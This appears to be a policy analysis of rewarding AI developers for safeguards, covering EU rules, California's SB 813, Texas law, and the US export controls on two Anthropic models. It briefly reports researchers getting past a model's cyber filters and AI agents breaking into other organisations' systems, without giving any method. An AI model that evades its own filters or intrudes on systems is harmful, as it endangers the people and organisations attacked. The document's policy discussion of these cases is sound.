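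The EU's rule for withdrawing relief depends on the developer reporting that the facts have changed. This suits relief based on a model's capability, since a developer knows when it has trained its model further, but it is less suited to relief based on filters, because an outsider can discover a way around them without the developer knowing. Theft is harder still to address, because thieves who copy a model can run it without the developer's filters and account monitoring. The danger then depends on what the model can do without those safeguards.

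These points are strong arguments against a lower designation and against dropping incident reports or evaluations. They are much weaker arguments against dropping a duty that gives the regulator little information, and they also carry less weight where the law requires little monitoring. California, for example, requires no audit, so the state has to judge safeguards largely from developers' own written accounts, whether or not it gives credit for them.

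Capability is also hard to measure. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for other criteria. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measures, to set limits on their own progress, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

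### What the obligations cost

The complaint about needless expense depends on how large the expense is, and good figures are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed breakdown for general-purpose models. The organisation, which wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of a demanding draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act. It assumed that evaluating each model would take five extra staff on San Francisco salaries three months for the smallest models and more than five months for the largest.

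| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

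The last column may understate the burden, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. The same €1.41 million is between 1% and 2% of that.

Critics of regulation produce cost estimates of the same order. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots how long a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These guesses deserve little weight, since they come from language models and New York has since amended the bill. But even at $395 an hour, a contractor's rate for software engineers quoted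 in Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the highest answer comes to $1.1 million, about 0.2% of the revenue at which New York's heavier duties begin.

Official estimates can be lower. The US Commerce Department expected a proposed rule on quarterly reports about advanced AI to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade associations said this was far too low, and one technology executive predicted a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart distrusts all such figures, with some reason, since agencies often rely on an individual analyst's judgement and congressional auditors found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million.

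Some published percentages are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. These estimates apply to some AI systems and models, not to frontier developers in particular. If both figures were true of the same project, it would cost about €2.4 million to develop, which is too little to develop a frontier model.

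### Whether relief is large enough to matter

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. If complete relief from the paperwork saved a developer $1.5 million on a $300 million programme, the saving would be 0.5 per cent. In the earlier four-firm example, where the cheapest upgrade cost $8 million a year, a $1.5 million credit would not have led any firm to upgrade.

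Avoiding delay could be worth more. Suppose Pennick's new model will add 20% to its yearly revenue of $700 million, or about $2.7 million a week. Skipping a four-week outside evaluation would then bring in almost $11 million, several times what Pennick would save on paperwork. This estimate is generous because it ignores the cost of serving the extra customers. It also assumes that the evaluation holds up the launch instead of running alongside other work, and that Pennick loses the sales for good instead of making them a month later. The American state laws leave less room for such savings, since they do not make developers wait for official approval.

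Large developers do not act as though compliance costs were their main worry. Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants a tougher version of a law it had opposed. This is weak evidence, since both companies may have other motives, such as repairing a reputation or burdening rivals, but it is consistent with the cost estimates.

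Relief from paperwork therefore gives a government little influence over the largest developers. A credit would change their behaviour only if most of its value came from faster launches or reduced legal exposure. These concessions would also harm the public most if the safeguards turned out to be bad.

### Who can afford to prove it

A useless procedure is a waste even for a rich company, so the fairness argument doesn't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Rinehart asks why the RAISE bill should make a developer whose safety protocols work keep testing records for five years, and why a model that has passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness.

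Records are needed even when a protocol works today, because it may fail later, and investigators will then need to know when it began to fail. The question about audits is harder to dismiss, but if two checks really do test the same things, a legislature can drop one for everybody without first deciding whose safeguards are good.

Even without credit for safeguards, the laws favour careful developers to some extent, because complying costs them less. A developer with a testing team and a safety framework has to pay only for formalities, while one with neither has to build both. The Future Society excluded testing that leading companies were already doing from its cost estimate. In a passage Rinehart quotes, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE bill, said it would require few changes from what most AI companies already did.

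Small developers have a stronger complaint. By The Future Society's figures, compliance for a 10^26 model costs less than twice as much as for a 10^24 model, although the investment is 33 times as large. American legislators have addressed most of this problem with the $500 million revenue threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes neither the California nor the New York law as "scoped to apply to small developers", though a small company that trained a 10^26 model would still have the basic duties.

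A lower compute threshold could reopen the issue. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, believes a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later suggests the gap is smaller, but it doesn't undercut Sacks's concern about cost. If training costs rise in proportion to compute, a 10^25 model costs roughly $10 million to train, which a well-funded startup can afford.

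In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had also warned that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Whether a 10^25 threshold would do so depends largely on whether it comes with a size test. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposed threshold as applying to large developers.

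Credit would be a poor way to help small companies, because demonstrating safeguards costs money too. Suppose a demonstration costs $3 million and credit saves $1.5 million per model. A developer that releases six models a year with the same filters would save $9 million, for a net gain of $6 million. The European Commission accepts that providers can develop some mitigations once and apply them to all their models. Pennick, with a single model, would lose $1.5 million by applying, so it would not apply even if its filters were better. An application fee like the one Singh and colleagues propose to deter careless firms would also deter more firms like Pennick.

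A government could put Pennick and its larger rival on an equal footing by paying for the demonstrations, but the public would bear the cost. If the aim is only to spare small developers, a revenue threshold does so without requiring anyone to demonstrate safeguards. But it also spares careless small developers, including any that build the small but dangerous models Newsom had in mind.

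## What happened when California proposed legal protection for certified AI?

The largest AI developers would gain little from lighter paperwork, but protection from lawsuits could be worth a great deal to them. In March 2025 California legislators began work on SB 813, a bill that offered this protection to any developer whose model held a private certificate. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, after amendments had removed the protection.

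### Ball's case for a voluntary scheme

Ball (2025) proposed a similar bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private certifiers, and developers could choose to submit to one. The certifier would check that the developer met a "heightened" standard of care, stricter than the ordinary care the law expects of everyone. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims, which are private lawsuits over injury or damage, when the harm came from a user misusing its model. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, though he wrote that the views in the paper were his own.

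If a criminal got past the filters on a model from Pennick, the hypothetical developer, and used it in a cyberattack, the victims could sue the criminal but not Pennick. They could still sue Pennick if the model did the damage without anyone misusing it.

Ball preferred this to a legal requirement partly because he doubted that a government regulator could keep up. He put the yearly improvement in AI algorithms at about 400%, and expected researchers to solve problems such as controlling models piecemeal and never perfectly. He also thought nobody yet knew which kind of oversight would work. Under his scheme the government could authorise many certifiers with different technical standards and methods, and see which did best. (He included protections against certifiers competing to ask for less.)

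Ball's remaining reason was political. He saw the United States developing AI with very few rules designed for it, and thought strict control was not a realistic option. He aimed instead for "a modicum of order", which governments often achieve by offering benefits as well as threatening penalties.

Developers will join a voluntary scheme only if the legal protection is worth more to them than the oversight costs. A careless developer can decline and carry on as before, facing only the lawsuits it could already face.

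Ball also disliked compute thresholds. He argued that a threshold set at today's frontier would eventually cover small firms, and that the thresholds of the time had missed models that owed their abilities to later stages of training. He wanted certifiers to oversee whole companies, including their internal processes and the models they kept for their own use. He limited the scheme to software, leaving self-driving cars, robots and drones to existing law.

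Ball's protection is narrower than full immunity because it focuses on misuse, but misuse is also where a frontier developer's filters and account monitoring matter most. If Pennick could no longer lose a lawsuit over a misused model, its reason to maintain those filters would have to come from its customers, the certifier or a regulator. Ball's list of what a governance system should encourage includes resistance to attacks on filters and monitoring for illicit requests, so a certifier that followed it would at least be checking the relevant safeguards.

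### The first version of SB 813

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. On 26 March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text. Under the new version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would approve private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. Certifiers would assess AI models and applications, and a certificate would provide an "affirmative defense" to claims for personal injury or property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence allows a defendant to win even if everything the injured person alleges is true.

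California's proposal went much further than Ball's. It covered every kind of AI, including the physical systems he had left out. It applied whether or not anyone had misused the model. Because the text did not limit the defence to developers, a company that bought a certified system and used it carelessly could also claim the defence.

To win approval, a certifier would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. The plan would also have to explain when an updated model would need a new certificate and what would happen if a developer stopped complying. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it. Certifiers would audit their own independence from the AI industry each year and report the results. If a certified model caused significant harm, the Attorney General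 could revoke the certifier's approval, but the developer would keep its defence against legal claims by the people already hurt.

### Whether immunity would make developers careless

Legislative staff argued against this defence in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing. California law generally makes people pay for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. This compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to keep looking for dangers. Once certified, staff argued, a developer with immunity would have little economic reason to do more than the certifier required, even as new risks appeared.

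The committee gave the example of a self-driving car. A developer gets an AI driving application certified and sells it to a company with a fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Since neither firm intended the death, the pedestrian's family cannot recover damages from either. The bill's only penalty is that the certifier might lose its approval.

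Staff pointed out that immunity could give a company using a certified model a reason not to investigate the model's dangers, because knowing about them might help a victim prove intent.

The strength of the protection can determine whether a certified developer fixes a flaw it discovers later. Suppose Pennick learns, after obtaining its certificate, of a new way around its filters. Closing the gap would cost $3 million, and leaving it open carries a 2% chance that somebody will use it to do $400 million of damage. If the victims could sue and were sure to win, Pennick would expect to pay $8 million on average for leaving the gap open, so it would close it. With a complete defence, it would expect to pay nothing and would save $3 million by leaving the gap open. If a weaker protection halved the victims' chance of winning, Pennick's expected damages would be $4 million, and closing the gap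 would still save it money. If the protection cut their chance to a quarter, expected damages would be only $2 million, and closing the gap would cost Pennick more than leaving it open.

The calculation leaves out the risk of losing the certificate. The bill required certifiers to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If the certificate was worth $10 million a year to Pennick, a 30% chance of losing it would be enough to justify the repair. A developer with immunity can therefore still have a reason to take care, provided that the certifier is likely to notice the gap and act on it. The committee doubted that anyone would make sure certifiers did this. It saw no clear way for the Attorney General to monitor them beyond reading their own reports, and it thought certifiers that competed for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

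Another weakness was that the defence depended on whether the model held a certificate when the injury happened, so a developer would be protected for any injury that happened before the certifier withdrew it. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity noted that the defence would hold even if the certifier had already begun withdrawing the certificate.

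The coalition's example was an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger aircraft. Ball's proposal would have excluded both the drone and the committee's self-driving car, and it would not have covered accidents. Both examples are good arguments against SB 813 as McNerney first wrote it, but they barely apply to Ball's narrower proposal. The committee's example of a certified companion chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves is more relevant, because a chatbot is software. Even then, Ball's scheme would give the developer a defence only if it could blame the user for misusing the product.

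### Opponents and supporters

Fathom argued that the bill would align legal protection, regulation and commercial interest. It compared the certifiers to the private body that writes American accounting standards and to the LEED programme for rating green buildings. Fathom also hoped to become a certifier. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. It therefore had a stake in a law that would make certificates valuable, though this does not make its arguments wrong.

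The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, saw no need for special protection because a company that follows good industry standards can already present this in court as evidence that it took proper care. That argument would probably help a company whose certifier had strong standards, but if the standards were weak, the proposed protection would prevent victims from pointing this out.

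The civil society coalition wanted the liability protection removed. It argued that if AI can do substantial harm, legislators should require developers to accept regulation, as they do for other dangerous products. It also objected to giving private bodies so much public authority under such loose instructions. The bill seemed to oblige the Attorney General to approve at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

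Business groups whose members stood to gain from immunity also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague, that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying organizations. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to rely on established international standards bodies.

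Supporters had answers to some of these objections. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining answerable to government. According to the bill's preamble, reducing litigation risk would promote "heightened care", since developers would have to meet the certifiers' standards to get the legal protection.

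The reply about heightened care is the stronger one. If a certifier demanded more than negligence law does, developers that joined would be more careful, and society might reasonably accept fewer lawsuits in exchange. But an affirmative defence would stop courts from checking whether the certifier had demanded more. The reply about speed is a reason to think private experts might write better standards than a legislature, but it doesn't show why a developer that follows those standards needs immunity. The committee considered independent evaluation a strong aim, and suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough.

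### From a defence to a presumption

McNerney agreed to weaken the defence before the committee voted. In the version of 1 May 2025, a certificate created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with any admissible evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to none. It also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers, and clarified that certificates applied to particular models and applications. Ball had wanted oversight of whole companies because models change so often.

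The new text resolved most of the problem in the self-driving example. The presumption protected only developers, so the family could sue the fleet company in the usual way, and the company's knowledge of the safety problems would count against it. The family could also sue the developer if they had evidence that it had been careless.

The presumption may not have been worth much to developers. A plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so a presumption that gives way to such evidence changes the formal legal position very little. It might still have helped a developer settle for less or impress a jury. McNerney had made the protection safer for the public but much less likely to change developers' behavior.

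Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, even suggested that the presumption might encourage additional lawsuits and complicate trials. They estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500. The committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, and it made no further progress that year.

### How the reward disappeared

When McNerney revived SB 813 on 5 January 2026, he removed the presumption. Certifiers became independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a new state commission replaced the Attorney General in approving them. IVOs would still certify models, but a certificate no longer had any stated effect in a lawsuit. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

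In June McNerney rewrote the bill again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a commission that would publish two kinds of standard. Ordinary auditors could apply a "minimum compliance standard", which would test whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. IVOs would specialise in an "advanced safety standard", which would test whether the system substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practice and achieved demonstrable results.

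The advanced standard came close to being official recognition for better safeguards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked it because it would give developers that exceeded the minimum a credible way to show they had done so. But meeting the standard would not have freed developers from any duty. Fathom, which had once stressed legal protection, now emphasised that a developer with an IVO's approval would have an advantage in the market. That advantage could still have been a useful incentive if customers knew what the standard meant and cared enough to pay for it.

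The Chamber of Commerce objected to this version, arguing that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. California's Department of Technology, which already advises the legislature on updating SB 53's definitions, feared that the commission would issue competing recommendations. Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the programme to cost tens of millions of dollars.

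The cost may explain why McNerney removed the commission and its standards on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the change in a letter but continued to oppose the bill. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

| Version | Who would approve certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
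| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified model's developer took reasonable care, until it sees contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit to a published standard is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

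### What the enacted law gives a developer

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, mostly concerns the auditors of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can apply to become an IVO, what qualifies it, and what conduct could lead it to lose that status. An IVO must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and that its staff have enough technical expertise. It may charge developers a market rate for assessments, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

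Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and a developer that hires one gets no certificate from the state, no exemption from SB 53 and no presumption in court. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

One sentence still concerns lawsuits, with wording that the Assembly privacy committee added in July 2026. When somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If Pennick were sued over a misused model, it could tell the court about its audit, and the court would decide how much the audit proved. The Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that companies could already make this kind of argument, so the sentence probably does little to help Pennick.

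It could even work against developers, because an audit that found serious weaknesses would also be relevant, and a victim could use it. BSA complained that the law never defines "identified standards", and that courts might come to expect voluntary audits and see a developer without one as careless. Developers would then have a reason to seek audits, but it would be fear of liability rather than hope of escaping it. Audits may have few standards to follow for now, since the final text asks working groups to help identify standards and no longer requires the state to write any.

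A companion bill on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, became law on the same day as SB 813 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under a 2025 version analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, auditors had to enrol with the state, pay a fee and disclose their procedures before carrying out any AI audit required by state law. For several months in 2026, SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 also passed. Together, the two laws begin to build an auditing profession but don't give developers much reason to use it.

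### Why the protection failed

The legislature never held a floor vote on liability protection. The only committee to vote on the merits of the presumption approved it unanimously, so it might have passed if McNerney had kept it. Still, the list of opponents suggests that the protection reduced support for the bill. The Consumer Attorneys and the three civil society groups were still listed in January 2026, a few weeks after McNerney removed the presumption. By July none of them were listed, and several safety and children's groups supported the bill.

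Offering immunity did not win the support of industry groups either. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill both when it offered near-complete immunity and when it offered none. A trade association may care more about uncertain new rules for all its members than about a benefit for the few that could get certified. A government that offers legal protection in exchange for cooperation should not assume that the industry will publicly support the offer.

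Meanwhile, the political case for a voluntary scheme had weakened. Ball had assumed that strict rules were unavailable. But in 2026 Illinois made annual audits compulsory for large frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the requirement. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and compared frontier models to aircraft. Anthropic also supported the final version of SB 813, but wrote that more was needed to make developers put safeguards in place. When companies publicly accept compulsory checks, it is harder to argue that they need a reward to agree to voluntary ones.

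However, California was not ready to make audits compulsory. SB 53 and three other AI bills initially required outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement each time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suspected that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. It quoted a letter in which four business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Their claim is an argument against mandatory audits, but it applies at least as strongly to liability protection, because if there are too few competent auditors to check whether developers obey the law, there are also too few to decide which developers should be safe from lawsuits.

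When the final bill passed, McNerney said in a statement that California should take the lead on assessing AI's risks because Washington was unable or unwilling to (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). He did not present the bill as a bargain with developers.

### Other states and Congress

Other legislatures have taken up the IVO but have not agreed on its purpose. Virginia has ordered a study, according to DLA Piper, and Connecticut has a pilot programme under its SB 5. Ohio's HB 628 proposes a presumption in developers' favour, the part of the idea that California dropped.

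In Congress, the IVO's proposed role is closer to that of an inspector. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, which would require every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO. Twice a year, the IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its safety framework and mitigations were adequate. The developer would have to give it unredacted documents and access to staff. A federal centre would license IVOs, receive their findings and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General for enforcement. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would require the largest developers to retain an IVO.

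If every large developer has to hire an IVO, customers and regulators can't tell which developers are careful by checking whether they hired one. They would have to look at what the IVO found. But a mandate also covers developers that would never volunteer, which Ball's scheme could not do.

No developer ever held a certificate under SB 813, because the version that offered legal protection never became law. California's experience has therefore tested neither the Judiciary Committee's prediction that protected developers would stop looking for new dangers nor Fathom's prediction that they would compete to be safer. It also doesn't show whether the presumption was generous enough to attract any developers.

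Ohio would be a better test if it enacted its presumption. Even then, a count of certified developers would reveal little, since many of them might be getting credit for safeguards they would have had anyway. Researchers would need to measure developers' safeguards before the law took effect and again some years later, and compare developers that sought certificates with those that did not. Connecticut could start taking these measurements in its pilot without promising any developer protection from lawsuits.

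## What rewards for safeguards do other AI rules offer?

California removed its reward before any developer could use it. Other governments have offered developers benefits for good conduct, or just for promising it, and some developers have accepted. These benefits differ in how much they are worth and how much evidence developers must provide to get them.

| Arrangement | What the developer must show | What it gets | Sign of changed conduct |
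|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A signature, then regular documents | Simpler proof of compliance and perhaps smaller fines | Weak, since leading signatories already had safety frameworks |
| Texas AI law | That it found its own violation | No penalty for that violation | Too early to tell |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Nothing the government has published | Permission to offer two models again | Strong, since Anthropic built a new filter within weeks |
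| White House accord, September 2026 | A signature | Nothing explicit | Weak, since companies already did some of what it asks |

### What signing the EU Code brings

When developers sign the Code of Practice, the European Commission focuses enforcement on whether they follow the Code's measures. The Commission suggests that those who don't sign provide a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's, so they may still have to work through the whole document.

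Signing the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers limited legal certainty. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only developers that follow harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards meant to replace the Code, will be presumed to comply. The reduction in fines is also uncertain, because the Commission's guidelines say that it "may" count commitments in a developer's favour, and only those the developer has implemented.

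After signing, a developer must write a safety framework, analyse each systemic risk, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a report on the model before release. But developers whose reports describe better safeguards do not receive greater benefits.

The Code comes closer to rewarding demonstrated safety by exempting models from outside evaluation if they are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of the relevant dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences. It must not create materially different ways to cause harm, and there must be no known change in its design or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. The old model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment. Developers of exempt models also do not have to give outside evaluators free access to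 them after release.

Suppose Pennick builds a successor that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and gives it new filters that let through a tenth as many dangerous requests. The remaining risk might well be lower, but the model would not qualify for the exemption because its capabilities have increased. A near copy of the old model with the old filters would qualify. The exemption sensibly saves developers from repeating work, but it gives Pennick no reason to build better filters.

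Another exemption depends only on a model's capability. Signatories don't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done since

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Under the Commission's guidelines, xAI must therefore prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

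Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta apparently valued the freedom it would give up by signing more than easier supervision. xAI's choice suggests that safety measures were not the main obstacle for at least some critics of the Code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards, recall a model from the market and impose fines. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations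 of both, possibly before the end of the month.

Both companies had signed the Code, so signing does not protect a developer after a serious incident. But this is little help in judging whether signatories get an easier time in ordinary supervision, which would require comparing them with non-signatories, such as Meta, that have similar records.

There is also little evidence that the benefits improved anyone's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed. Signing may have made those frameworks more detailed and harder to abandon, but much of the benefit seems to reward these companies for what they had already done.

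### The Texas defence

Texas offers a more explicit legal benefit. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or cause certain other harms. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. If a violation can be corrected, the developer has 60 days after a warning to do so before facing a penalty of up to $12,000. Penalties can reach $200,000 for violations that cannot be corrected and $40,000 a day for those that continue.

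A developer escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself through user feedback, through testing (including attempts to make the system misbehave), or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the developer "substantially complies" with a recognised risk framework. The Act names the generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

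Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a complete defence, because the developer must also have found the violation. This gives developers a reason to look for problems, whereas the immunity in California's first bill could have given companies a reason to avoid finding out about them. But the guidance doesn't set a minimum standard for how well a filter must work. It recommends ways to organise responsibility and to identify, measure and manage risks, so a developer could follow it conscientiously and still have weak safeguards.

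The defence would barely help Pennick. If a criminal got past its filters, Pennick would not have intended the harm, so it would not have broken this law. The Act separately protects a developer when someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the developer had filters. Victims cannot sue under the Act, and the defence does not stop them from suing for negligence under other law. Even the highest fine for a single violation is tiny compared with Pennick's $700 million revenue.

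Any effect of Texas's reward on developers' conduct would be hard to detect. NIST published its main framework in 2023 and its generative AI profile in 2024, so a developer that follows them today may have started long before Texas offered the reward.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar defence with a stricter condition. The Act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A developer could defend itself if it had found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. But legislators postponed the Act until 30 June 2026 while they argued over a replacement. The defence could not have changed anyone's conduct before then, and it probably did not survive.

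### Whether safeguards won back two Anthropic models

No US federal law reduces a developer's duties in return for safeguards. In June 2026, however, the federal government took two models off the market after researchers found a gap in one model's filters, and let them return after Anthropic closed the gap.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

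On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of their use by military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

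Mythos came back first, on 26 June, for a list of approved organisations. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos had weaker filters than Fable, so the restriction on who could use it is a more likely reason for its earlier return than its filters. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

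By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

The order of events suggests that the new filter helped secure Fable's return, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But the public record does not establish that the filter was a condition of the return. Anthropic does not describe it as one, and the terms of the 30 June letter, as reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), do not mention it. Lutnick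 wrote in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

The full correspondence might settle the question, but the government does not make such letters public, according to Just Security. After Mythos' partial release, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

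This is still the best evidence in these cases that government pressure changed a safeguard. Anthropic built the filter in under three weeks and accepted that it would block more harmless coding requests. The pressure came from losing access to the market, which is worth far more to a developer than less paperwork. But the filter was designed to address one known technique and may have done little against others.

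This case could discourage other developers from investing in safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It later found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. If those findings are right, Anthropic lost its best products over a gap that gave attackers nothing new. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, and officials might reply that a gap matters more when the model is more dangerous. According to Axios, the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

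A developer deciding whether to pay for better filters needs to know what it will get in return. In this case, the developer could not even know what standard it had to meet, and Lutnick could change his mind afterwards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises this unpredictability as confusing for markets and bad for security.

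OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. At the government's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June, and waited until July for permission to release them broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these episodes turned a supposedly voluntary scheme for testing models into a licensing system, although the president's order creating the scheme explicitly said it did not create one. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the scheme's framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. If the administration published a standard and promised faster approval to developers that met it, the scheme would be much closer to mitigation credit.

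### The White House accord

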